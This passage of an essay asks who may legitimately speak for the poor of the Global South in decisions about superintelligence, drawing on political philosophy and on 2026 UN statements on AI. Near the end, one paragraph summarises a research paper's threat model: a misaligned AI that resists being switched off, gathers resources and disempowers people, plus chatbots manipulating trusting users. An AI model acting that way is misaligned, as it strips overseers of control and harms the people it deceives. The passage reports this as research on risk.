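All of this evidence concerns what people do for themselves or their families. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight asked people in poor communities in Ghana and Kenya which of two programmes they would choose for the community, one that would save lives or one that would give cash to poor families. IDinsight ran the survey for GiveWell, an American group that recommends charities and has to decide how preventing a death compares with raising incomes.

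Respondents gave saving lives more weight, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell previously had. They also valued saving young children more than saving adults. A substantial minority chose the programme that saved lives no matter how many families would receive cash from the other one. These people knew what extra money would mean to a poor household, and they still did not think that a person's life has little value because their income is low.

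The choice was hypothetical, and those who picked the life-saving programme gave up nothing of their own. Given the Kenyan water study, we should expect such answers to show more concern for health than people's behaviour does. But behaviour may not be the better guide. A mother who takes the nearer spring decides while tired and without spare cash. Those limits don't apply when she tells an interviewer how a charity should spend its money, and a decision about AI would not come out of her household budget either.

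### From choices to policy

Governments use these values to decide which safety measures are worth paying for, so low values lead to less safety. In a simulation by Kremer and colleagues, a planner who values clean water as the Kenyan households do would protect 29 percent of the springs. A planner who values each year of healthy life at $125, about five times the households' own figure, would protect 74 percent.

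León and Miguel make a similar calculation for a proposed new airport on the Freetown side of the water, which would cost $312 million and save nine or ten lives a year. At $577,000 per life, the safety benefit is worth about $60 million in total. At Jones's American figure, it would be worth about $1 billion, roughly three times the cost of the airport.

When a planner decides how to spend a poor person's own money, putting a low value on reducing risks to her life can respect her priorities. If she would rather have a roof than a cleaner spring, a planner who insists on the spring is overruling her. The low value becomes a problem when someone uses it to decide who should bear a harm.

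In a memo he signed in December 1991, Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, asked whether the Bank should encourage polluting industries to move to poor countries. One reason given was that the cost of illness and death from pollution depends on lost earnings, so it is lowest where wages are lowest. Another was that people want a clean environment more as they grow richer. The memo leaked, and *The Economist* published it in early 1992, causing an outcry, especially in poor countries.

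Summers said the passage was ironic and meant to sharpen an internal debate. Lant Pritchett, an economist on his staff who drafted the memo, later said the leaked version left out context that made this clear. The text gives this defence some support, since it ends with the remark that the objections to such a scheme, such as appeals to moral rights or missing markets, would count against almost every Bank proposal for freer trade. That could be a joke about the Bank's critics or a warning about the Bank's own habits of thought. Either way, the reasoning follows from measuring harm by lost earnings, which makes a poor person's death a smaller loss because less is lost in wages.

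A few years later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had a similar dispute in earnest. For its 1995 report, a team led by the economist David Pearce reviewed estimates of the damage from global warming. The estimates valued deaths by what people in each region would pay to avoid them, so a death in a rich country counted many times as much as a death in a poor one. The Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, organised protests, and delegates from India and other developing countries objected. Pearce's team replied that the figures measured what people were willing to pay, not the worth of human beings, and refused to change the chapter. Governments approved a summary that did not endorse the figures and stated that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

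Pearce was right about what the figures measure, but adding them together treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. In the earlier example, the American's statistical life is worth $500,000 and Esnart's $11,400, so an unweighted total would count one American death as heavily as 44 deaths in her town. But the American also consumes 44 times as much as she does, and Jones's model with gamma set to 1 assumes that an extra dollar is therefore worth 44 times as much to her. On that assumption, weighting the dollars accordingly makes the two deaths count equally. Adding up the costs and benefits of superintelligence in unweighted dollars would likewise undercount both the deaths and the gains of the poor.

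Critics of the IPCC chapter also objected to asking what the victims would pay to avoid the warming. People in Bangladesh had done little to cause it, so the appropriate question might be how much others would have to pay them to put up with it. The two amounts can be very different for someone with almost no money. Esnart can pay at most a few dollars to avoid a danger, but her poverty doesn't limit what she could demand to accept it, and she could refuse any offer.

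## When may someone speak for people who did not choose them?

Esnart could refuse any offer, but somebody would have to make her one first. Philosophers, economists and campaigners have argued about what people like her stand to gain or lose from AI, but she didn't choose any of them to speak for her. Feminists, postcolonial critics and theorists of democracy have long disagreed about when someone may speak for others without being chosen.

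### Why it matters who is speaking

The philosopher Linda Alcoff begins *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) with three true stories. In the first, Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote about the lives of Native women in the first person, as if she were one of them. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked her to step aside because her books were weakening their position, and she agreed. In the second, the Panamanian ruler Manuel Noriega annulled an election in 1989. President George H. W. Bush announced that the people of Panama had spoken and wanted Noriega out, and then planned an invasion. In the third, a prestigious theorist came to Alcoff's university to lecture on the politics of postmodernism. He told the audience that as a white man he couldn't speak for feminist and postcolonial critics, so he lectured on architecture instead.

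Bush was probably right about Noriega, whose opponents had won by a wide margin in independent counts of the vote. But the people who voted against Noriega were not voting for an invasion. Similarly, Esnart wants a cure, but she may not want engineers to launch a superintelligence to get it.

Alcoff gives two reasons why speaking for others has come to seem suspect. First, a person's place in society affects what she notices and what her words mean, and nobody can fully escape that position. If Esnart says that the launch is worth the risk, she is testifying about her own life. If a professor says it, he is making a prediction about her life, and if the head of an AI company says it, listeners will suspect him of lobbying. Second, privileged people who spoke for less privileged ones have often made things worse for them. The objection to Cameron was about her effect on Native writers, and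 nobody questioned her intentions.

The obvious rules for who may speak for others don't work well. If people may speak only for their own group, someone has to decide where the group ends. Alcoff, who is half white American and half Panamanian mestiza, belongs to several groups that conflict with one another. A software engineer in Bangalore and a tomato seller in Malawi both live in the Global South, but that doesn't seem to entitle the engineer to speak for the tomato seller. If people may speak only for themselves, those with influence have an excuse to ignore everyone else's troubles. Explicit permission helps, but the representative still has to interpret what the other person would want, as Alcoff's partner did when she asked him to speak for her while she was in hospital to give birth. She adds that the people being represented rarely have the power to give such permission, or any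 power over the representative.

Alcoff therefore rejects a general retreat from speaking for others. The theorist who talked about architecture did nothing for the people he was afraid of misrepresenting. Silence also leaves the subject to people with fewer scruples, and speaking only for oneself is a convenient way to avoid being wrong about others. Some people do a group a great deal of good by speaking for it, and Alcoff would not want to undermine Rigoberta Menchú, the Maya activist who spoke for the indigenous people of Guatemala during its civil war.

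Alcoff proposes questions for anyone who is about to speak for others, rather than a ban on doing so. Speakers should ask why they want to speak and whether it would be better not to. They should also ask how their own position affects what they say, whether they are answerable to the people concerned and will listen to their criticism, and what effects their words will have once they reach an audience. She gives the last question the most weight, because a well-meant and accurate statement can still harm the people it describes.

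We can use these questions to judge how much to trust a speaker, but not whether his claims are true. Alcoff accepts this, and holds that a speaker's position is relevant to the truth of his claims but does not settle it. If Bostrom's formula is wrong about Esnart, the mistake is in the formula or in the numbers he puts into it, and his position at most helps to explain why he did not notice.

### Standing in for people and portraying them

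The word "representation" has two meanings for which German has separate words. *Vertretung* means acting on someone's behalf, as a lawyer does for a client, and *Darstellung* means depicting someone, as a painter does. In her 1988 essay *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak argues that people who confuse the two can present their description of a group as authority to speak for it. By "subaltern" she means people cut off from the channels through which others make themselves heard.

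Spivak takes her example from Karl Marx, who tried to explain why French smallholders supported Louis Napoleon, the president who made himself emperor in 1852. The smallholders all had much the same interests, but in the passage Spivak quotes, Marx says this had not produced a feeling of community, national ties or a political organisation. Louis Napoleon could therefore rule in their name, helped by presenting himself as heir to the first Napoleon. Similarly, the 811 million people who live on less than $3 a day can be described as a group because they share an income bracket, but they have no organisation that could instruct or dismiss a spokesman.

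Spivak also criticises intellectuals who say they have stopped representing anyone. In a published conversation, the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze suggested that the masses know their own situation perfectly well and can speak for themselves. Spivak replies that they still described what workers want, while writing as though they had no position of their own. A writer who claims merely to pass on the hopes of young people in poor countries can make the same mistake, because he has chosen whom to interview and which answers to print.

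She then discusses the British ban on widow-burning in colonial India. The British justified it as a rescue, which Spivak sums up as "White men are saving brown women from brown men." Indian defenders of the custom answered that the widows wanted to die. The British were making a claim about the women's interests and the Indian defenders about their wishes, but the records contain almost nothing from the widows themselves. People who argue about AI can easily repeat this pattern by claiming to save the poor from disease or from Silicon Valley without citing what poor people say.

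The essay ends with Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. She belonged to a group fighting for independence and had been unable to carry out an assassination. She waited until she was menstruating, apparently so that nobody would assume she had killed herself over an illicit pregnancy. Her family still misunderstood what she had tried to say. When Spivak asked about her decades later, Bhubaneswari's own nieces said it had been a case of illicit love. This upset Spivak so much that she wrote that the subaltern cannot speak, a statement she later called "an inadvisable remark" in *Critique of Postcolonial Reason*.

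Spivak's reading of the suicide is also an interpretation on behalf of someone who can't correct it. But unlike the nieces' version, it fits the timing and what the woman's family learned about her politics. Good evidence can therefore support a claim about people who can't speak for themselves. The case also shows why asking people questions may not be enough. If an interviewer asks Esnart about the launch and she talks about her grandchildren's school fees, he may record "no opinion" even though she has told him what she is afraid of losing.

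### What gives a representative authority

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin examines two common accounts of when representation is legitimate. On the first, the group must have authorised the representative to act for it, for instance in an election. On the second, the representative must answer to the group afterwards, and the group can remove her. Pitkin finds both incomplete because they describe how a representative's term begins and ends but not what she should do in between. Pitkin adds that a representative must act in people's interests and be responsive to them, and owes them a good explanation if she goes against their wishes.

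Neither Bostrom nor Jones meets these conditions in Esnart's case, and neither claims to. She didn't authorise them, she can't remove them, and they wouldn't find out if she disagreed. The same is true of nearly everyone who writes about the poor and AI, including those who want AI to slow down.

Elections cannot be the only basis for representation, though, because unelected people often represent others. Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), starts from a remark by the singer Bono, who campaigned for aid and debt relief. Bono said he represented many people in Africa who had no voice. He admitted that they hadn't asked him to and that it was cheeky, but he hoped they were glad he did.

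Saward treats representation as a claim, made to an audience, that someone stands for a group. Others can accept or reject the claim. Bono presented himself as standing for voiceless Africans, and his audience was mainly Western politicians and voters. Saward distinguishes the group as the claimant describes it from the actual people, who may not recognise themselves in the description. Africans include shopkeepers, trade unionists and members of parliament, many of whom have plenty to say. In Saward's view, a claim becomes legitimate only if the people it is about come to accept it, so a Western audience's approval is not enough.

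Some Africans did not accept Bono's claim to speak for them. In an *Open letter to Bono and Bob Geldof* (2010), Mariéme Jamme, who introduces herself as an African woman from Senegal, asked the two musicians to think differently about Africa. The journalist George Monbiot (2013) reported a complaint from activists in rich and poor countries that Bono occupied political space which Africans might otherwise have filled. Because world leaders treated him as the representative of the poor, they did not invite the poor to speak. African delegates objected similarly when a company used images of the hungry to promote genetically modified crops.

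Bono's supporters could answer that debt relief paid for schools and clinics, no matter who asked for it. If so, he did well on Alcoff's last question, about effects, and badly on her question about accountability. A campaigner can help people without representing them, but he should then say that he is arguing for what he believes would help, which is a more modest claim that others can check.

Townsend and Lupin, who study spokespersons, describe representatives who acquire authority by taking on the role and meeting no objection. In these cases, the group recognises that the person is speaking for it. Esnart hasn't heard of superintelligence, so the fact that she hasn't objected to anything written about it doesn't show that she accepts it.

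In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin asks what unelected representatives, whom she calls informal political representatives, owe the people they speak for. Her examples range from Martin Luther King to a neighbour at a city council meeting. According to Salkin, someone becomes an informal political representative when and because an audience treats her as speaking for others. The audience can therefore give her this role without the group's consent, and even without her own.

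Officials may act on what a representative tells them, which gives her power, and Salkin thinks that power brings duties. The representative should treat the group somewhat democratically by consulting its members, telling them what she is doing and welcoming their criticism. She also owes it to everyone else to pursue just aims. Even a small group will contain people who disagree with her. In Philosophy Talk's *Who Speaks For You?*, a broadcast with Salkin, one host praises a neighbour who complains to the council about noise on behalf of the whole street, and the other replies that he himself might be throwing the noisy party.

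Someone whom ministers quote as the voice of the poor cannot consult all 811 million of them, but she could consult a few hundred, say how she chose them, and report what the dissenters told her.

### The person who happens to be in the room

A simpler response to these worries is to invite someone from the group and defer to them. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues that this often gives power to the group's most advantaged members. He describes a call with Helen, a freelance journalist who had dropped a story because she felt she had no idea what it was like to be Black. She offered Táíwò her notes so that he could write it. Táíwò is Black, but he is a philosophy professor and hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

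Táíwò argues that schools, universities and immigration rules determine who reaches the rooms where people make decisions, and that they filter out those worst affected by the problem under discussion. American immigration law favoured skilled workers like his Nigerian parents. He compares the roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans with advanced degrees to the 82 million Nigerians who, by his figures, live on less than a dollar a day, which is more than 700 for each graduate. If a conference on AI invites one of these graduates to speak for Nigeria's poor, she is there because of advantages that they lack.

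He calls the result elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members take control of its political agenda and resources. They can do this without being dishonest. A professor from Lagos may sincerely believe that what Nigeria needs most from AI is access to research funding and computing power, and she may be right. But her salary depends on that access, and a farmer might have put the price of mobile data first.

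Deference also burdens the person who receives it. Táíwò doubts that suffering reliably teaches people anything about politics, and writes that "oppression is not a prep school". Esnart has learned a lot about clinics, prices and officials from living on $2.50 a day, but nothing about whether engineers can control a superintelligence, and it would be unfair to expect her to settle that.

Táíwò grants that the person others defer to may well know more than anyone else present, so he does not conclude that outsiders should stop listening. But he would rather change who is in the room, and his example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, which began in 2014. Residents noticed within a month that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad, while the state's environmental agency, with fifty trained scientists, insisted that it was safe. The residents recruited their own scientists, handed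 out sampling kits to neighbours and showed that the agency's report was fraudulent. The state later moved towards a settlement of $600 million. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch to the dangerous water was African-American, like many of the people it poisoned, but sharing their race did not make him a good representative.

The residents reported what they could see and smell, and the scientists provided laboratories. AI is a harder case because people can't see or smell a chance of extinction. But poor people are the best source for some of the inputs to the formulas that produce thresholds of acceptable risk, such as how much they value their present lives and whether new medicines reach their clinics.

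A representative who resembles her group may also seem less credible to audiences in a society that discriminates against that group. Salkin makes this point, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for gender research, in reply to the idea that resemblance makes a representative more credible.

### What anyone may say about the poor

Anyone may argue that the poor should prefer an earlier launch, because that is a claim about their interests. Similarly, a doctor can say that smokers would be better off quitting, even though they did not choose her to speak for them. Her claim is about their health, so a smoker who disagrees can point to evidence. Bostrom's version can also be corrected, because he states his formula and anyone can put in different numbers.

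Alcoff would warn that describing people often becomes speaking for them, as when Mindplex turned Bostrom's claim about interests into one about willingness. On Salkin's account, readers who think Bostrom is voicing the wishes of the poor can make him a representative against his will, and he would then have at least a duty to correct those readers. A company that wanted to launch early could also quote him to make its haste look like charity. These are good reasons to put his caveats next to the claim rather than in a note, but they don't make the claim false.

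"The poor want an earlier launch" is a claim about what people prefer, and it needs evidence of their preferences, which neither Bostrom's formula nor the existing polls provide. If a good survey found that 60 percent of the extremely poor wanted an early launch, most of them would want one, but more than 320 million people would not have said so. The survey would also not authorise anyone to bargain for the whole group. That takes a mandate, such as the one that members of a farmers' union give a delegate whom they can recall. The delegate may be entitled to demand an early launch on their behalf even if a later poll shows that many of them have changed their minds, although Pitkin would expect her to explain herself to them.

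"The poor cannot afford our caution" is the hardest of these sentences to assess, because it combines several claims. One is that delay harms poor people, which is surely true of those who will die waiting for a cure. Another is that this harm outweighs the danger AI poses to them, which depends on the odds, on whether the benefits would reach them and on what would happen to them otherwise. Both claims are about poor people's interests, and anyone may argue for them.

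But in that sentence the speaker also demands, on behalf of the poor, that other people stop being careful. The word "our" implies that comfortable people are cautious and the poor are not. Esnart has four grandchildren and may well be cautious. To make that demand for her, he would need either evidence that people like her want less caution or a mandate from them. Without either, he could say, "I think that caution will hurt poor people more than it helps them." This is less stirring, but the audience would know whose opinion they are hearing.

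### When the poor are invoked for caution

The same tests apply to people who appeal to the poor in favour of caution. Singh and Vale's argument that poorer populations are more exposed and more vulnerable to harm from AI is a claim about interests, so it needs measurements rather than a mandate. If a campaigner says that the Global South rejects superintelligence, he needs evidence that people there do. If he says that the voiceless are begging the rich to stop, he is speaking for people who have not asked him to, as Bono did, but Bono admitted this.

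Esnart will die within about three years if nothing changes. Anyone who speaks for her in favour of waiting is making a claim about what she wants, as much as anyone who speaks for her in favour of a launch. Some people think caution needs less justification because it leaves everyone as they are. That may affect what one is allowed to do, but it isn't evidence of what others want.

Asking that poor people have a say is safer than stating their views for them. Anthony and colleagues take the safer approach when they call for the Global South to have a larger role in governing AI. Táíwò's objection still applies to their proposal, because the people who fill that role may not be poor.

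### Who studies existential risk

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp apply similar criticisms to the scholars who study human extinction. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom then directed, and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They argue that one set of values, which they call the techno-utopian approach, dominates the field. It combines the hope that technology will turn humans into something better with the views that we should maximise total well-being in the universe and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They point out that, under Bostrom's early definition of existential risk, a peaceful and fair world that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe.

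Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share these values. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes this kind of maximising. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 percent were men. Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from billionaires. Cremer and Kemp borrow a definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power whose members would be unlikely to be picked at random from the population, and conclude that the field fits it.

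Judgements about acceptable risk depend on values. Someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology sees danger in slowing technology down, while others see it in speeding technology up. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, writes that if we steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think about its future. Cremer and Kemp ask, "who is 'we'?" Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the coming century, yet his book recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp think a few scholars should not make that choice for everyone.

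One reply is that researchers' backgrounds have no bearing on whether they are right. Cremer and Kemp agree that being unrepresentative doesn't make a view false. They also want to separate the study of how likely extinction is from the ethics of which futures are worth a risk. Applied to Bostrom's formula, this would leave experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe and give the people who bear the risk more say over how much is acceptable. The division is imperfect because experts disagree about the probability, and their hopes for the technology may influence their estimates.

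Another reply is that one can take extinction seriously without accepting the values that Cremer and Kemp describe. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today, justifies spending far more on prevention. Jones's calculations also place no value on future generations. Even Bostrom's case for an early launch sets the far future aside, although its promise of lives lasting 1,400 years reflects a transhumanist hope. Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field's values therefore has less force against these arguments than against the older ones, but their question about who decides applies to all of them.

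Cremer and Kemp, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, are no more representative of humanity than the colleagues they criticise, and their own claims also need evidence. They write that the techno-utopian approach "is not representative of what most humans alive now believe", but a survey of philosophers and another of transhumanists can't establish that. They concede that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and they call for surveys and public deliberation to find out.

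Cremer and Kemp recommend a democratic, risk-averse approach, but those aims could conflict. If Bostrom is right about people's interests and people vote accordingly, a majority might choose a launch that Cremer and Kemp consider reckless. Future generations, who on many views would lose the most from extinction, have no vote.

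## Who represents the poor of the Global South in AI governance?

Governments can claim to speak for the poor with more authority than a singer or a philosopher, because many of them were elected. Most of them talked about AI at the opening of the UN General Assembly's yearly session in September 2026. *The Straits Times' At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future (2026)*, a Reuters report, quotes the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate. By his count, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022.

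### What the governments said

Nigeria was the most impatient with talk of danger. Vice President Kashim Shettima, who delivered President Bola Tinubu's address, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The address, published in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust among people. A year earlier, according to TVC News' *Nigeria demands Security Council seat, global debt action at UNGA 80*, Shettima asked mainly for access, saying that AI must stand for "Africa Included".

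The knife comparison works for misuse, but it leaves out the danger behind Bostrom's thresholds, that a system might act against everyone's wishes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had made that point in Geneva in July, when he said AI systems were "no longer tools awaiting instruction", as Dawn's *Don't let AI shape humanity's future* reports.

Pakistan took the danger more seriously. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must keep the power to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow and which capabilities it develops, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). But he said slowing the most advanced systems must not mean that a few countries set the pace and hold the others back, because a safety agenda could then become a way of shutting those others out.

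Pakistan repeated both points when the Council debated technology and conflict on 24 November. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that all states, including developing ones, should take part in developing new technologies (News, *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control*, 2026). He also warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not cut other countries off from technology, according to a Turkish account (*Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*).

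Other governments talked less about the speed of AI than about who writes the rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects several of their statements. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every state should have the chance to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for Africa to have a stake in those rules. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". She and Lamola connected AI to the minerals their countries sell to its manufacturers. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

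India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own AI models and decide how to use them. At the November debate, India's ambassador called for human oversight of AI in conflict, respect for sovereignty and action against terrorists' misuse of AI, according to Amar Ujala's *संयुक्त राष्ट्र* (2026). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively.

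Nearly all these governments want access to AI and a say over it, but that is not a position on risk, because a country could use its say to slow AI down or to speed it up. South Africa's minister talked about minerals and influence, while its president signed an appeal for mandatory safety tests. Jahangir and Hendrix collect no passage in which a government states what chance of catastrophe it would accept.

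Governments may also differ because they expect different gains. AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they act quickly on electricity, connectivity and skills, according to an August World Bank report cited by The Straits Times. The International Monetary Fund said in July that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade. A minister who believes the World Bank's forecast has far more reason to resist delay than one who believes the IMF's.

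### Where they can say it

Governments from poorer countries have several places to discuss AI, but can decide very little in most of them.

| Channel | Who takes part | Who chose them | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Leaders, officials, executives, researchers | The hosts, and the governments and companies that sent people | Voluntary commitments |
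| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Nothing; it reports on evidence without prescribing policy |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies, academics, civil society | Governments name their delegates; other bodies send their own | Nothing; its co-chairs publish a summary |
| BRICS summits | Leaders of the member states | Each country's own system, from elections in India to one-party rule in China | Joint declarations that bind nobody |
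| Finland–Norway appeal, September 2026 | 22 leaders at its launch | Each leader chose to sign | Nothing; it asks companies and governments to act |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | The UN Charter names five; the General Assembly elects ten | Binding measures, unless one of the five vetoes them |

The February summit in New Delhi was the first in its series held in a developing country. More than 20 heads of state and government attended, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times wrote that Africa was "nearly absent" while others announced billions of dollars, though it named officials or inventors from Nigeria, Egypt, South Africa and Rwanda who attended, including the makers of a Nigerian tool that transcribes speech in local languages. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the summit for a $3 billion fund to help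 developing countries build skills and obtain data and computing power. That is about 1 percent of the $278 billion that three American companies and two Indian conglomerates have promised to invest in India.

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel has only 40 members, so most of the UN's 193 member states have no citizen on it, and its members don't speak for their governments. It has published a first thematic brief and was due to meet in Barbados in November. The first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, was far more open. More than 4,000 people took part, and the organisers received some 1,600 written contributions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Guterres told participants that most countries "have had no say" in decisions about AI that will shape their futures. The next Dialogue is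 in New York in May 2027.

In their declaration at the BRICS summit in September, leaders called for both wider access to AI and stronger safeguards. ITWeb reports that South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that the group set up an independent scientific body to evaluate AI. Such a body could give poorer countries their own estimate of the dangers, so they would not have to rely on the companies that build AI or the governments that host those companies.

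Ramaphosa also signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. It calls for companies to test their most advanced models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. It also calls for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring countries together when AI passes agreed levels of capability. The leaders of Kenya, Türkiye and Kazakhstan signed too, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), as did those of several rich countries outside the West, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had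 not signed. The signatories could regulate AI at home, but most of the companies whose models they want tested are in the United States and China.

The Security Council could in principle set binding limits on AI, not just appeal for them. Pakistan and DR Congo both held elected seats on it in 2026, which allowed their ministers to address the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic there. But at the same meeting the United States rejected international controls, while China called for shared governance (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). Either country could veto such limits. In its address, Nigeria demanded two permanent seats for Africa, with a veto for as long as vetoes exist. Those seats would let African governments block decisions about AI, but not force the other members to adopt any.

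### Researchers who argue for attention to catastrophe

Some researchers want governments in the Global South to worry more about the most advanced AI systems. The fullest case is *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Its lead authors, Cecil Abungu and Marie Victoire Iradukunda, have both worked with the ILINA Program, which supports African researchers on AI safety. The paper defines "highly capable AI" as systems that match or outperform people at most economically valuable thinking and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision.

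Abungu and colleagues open their paper with Myanmar, where internet access rose from under 1 percent of people in 2011 to about 44 percent in 2020. People gained information and new ways to earn money, but online platforms also spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence. The paper gives six reasons to expect a more powerful technology to do worse harm.

Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour to richer ones. AI could let companies bring outsourced office work home and automate it, starting with telemarketing and IT services, and robots could later do the same to factory work. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but they have the infrastructure and skilled workers to capture most of the gains. Poorer countries would export less and depend even more on richer ones.

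Their second reason is war. In 2020 Africa had about 31 conflicts involving states, and in 2017 it had more than 50 between armed groups. Autonomous weapons make it easier for leaders to attack, because they face less anger at home when they don't lose soldiers. The weapons also let a small group attack on a large scale. AI could also guide people without expertise through making biological weapons. Some scholars doubt that armed groups in poor countries could get hold of such systems. Abungu and colleagues answer that foreign powers already arm these groups, that the groups could also get weapons through smugglers or use commercial drones, and that prices will fall.

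They also fear that AI will make dictatorships harsher and longer-lasting. A government could use AI agents to watch dissidents around the clock and send them threats and fake videos of their leaders, and it could use armed machines that would not refuse to fire on a crowd. By 1980, about 25 of 45 African countries had been under one-party or military rule. Many countries in the Global South still have corruptible courts, weak privacy laws and underfunded campaign groups. Researchers have already warned about AI surveillance of journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

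Their fourth reason is manipulation. Surveys from 2022 to 2024 found more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich countries, and Brazilians trusted it considerably more than they understood it. Arora sees hope in this optimism, while Abungu and colleagues worry that a persuasive machine could easily mislead these people. They add that only 66 percent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa could read in 2020, compared with 89 percent worldwide, and that less educated people are more likely to believe false scientific claims. This part of the argument is speculative, because believing a false article is different from giving in to a chatbot that knows a person well, and schooling may offer little protection against such a chatbot.

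The fifth reason is cultural. AI models learn mostly from text that overrepresents the West, then from feedback that reflects the values of the people who give it. If businesses and governments everywhere adopt these models, people may come to treat Western norms as their own. Abungu and colleagues doubt that retraining a model on local data would change its basic assumptions.

The last reason is that AI could kill many people, possibly everyone, without anyone intending it. Developers can't yet specify exactly what they want a system to do, and human evaluators sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal might resist being switched off, gather resources and eventually disempower people to stop them from interfering. Abungu and colleagues consider mass death in the Global South especially unjust if the technology comes from the North and mainly benefits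 it. They add that extinction would violate a duty of care for future generations found in the traditions of many communities there, citing an example from southern Africa.

The first five reasons depend on weaknesses that are more common in poorer countries, so they support the claim that these countries have more to fear from powerful AI. The last does not, because extinction would kill people in rich countries too. For the Global South, it adds a complaint about fairness and a value that outsiders might not expect people there to hold, a strong duty to their descendants. If many people in Malawi feel this duty, they have more to lose from extinction than their own years of life, but one example from southern Africa can't show how many do.

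Abungu and colleagues want governments to act while developers are still building highly capable AI, because a country can't easily keep out software that its citizens can reach online. They don't call for a halt. They give no probabilities for the dangers and don't weigh them against the diseases that the same systems might cure. When they wrote, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. They recommend expert groups on highly capable AI, national policies that address its dangers, and coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments. Kenya and South Africa joined such a coalition when they signed the September appeal, though two Nordic countries led it.

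The five authors were affiliated with Cambridge, Harvard, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, a Canadian think tank and Strathmore University in Nairobi. Táíwò's worry about who gets into the room therefore applies to them as it does to a professor from Lagos. But they argue about people's interests and don't claim that the poor asked them to do so.

### Does a state speak for its poor?

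Polls give mixed evidence on whether Nigerians back their government on AI. Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI in the Public First poll, but in Pew's 2025 interviews, more of them were mainly concerned than mainly excited, and fewer than half trusted Nigeria to regulate AI well. If distrust explains the anxiety about AI, as Tinubu claimed in his address, some of that distrust is directed at his own government.

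The Indian government has a stronger claim, because nearly nine in ten Indians trusted their country to regulate AI. This supports Jaishankar's view that each nation should shape its own AI less than it appears to, because many of them had heard nothing about the technology. Their trust gives the government some authority to decide, but it is weak evidence of which decision they would want, since they might trust it just as much if it had signed the appeal.

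Elections don't show what poor people want from AI governance either. Tinubu became president in 2023 with about 8.8 million votes, in a country of more than 200 million people, and probably few of those voters were thinking about AI. A vote covers everything a government does, and people who live on less than $3 a day have more urgent concerns. In the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, whose leaders also signed the appeal, voters can't remove the ruling family. Those leaders' signatures commit their states, but are even weaker evidence of what residents want, including the many poor migrant workers who aren't citizens.

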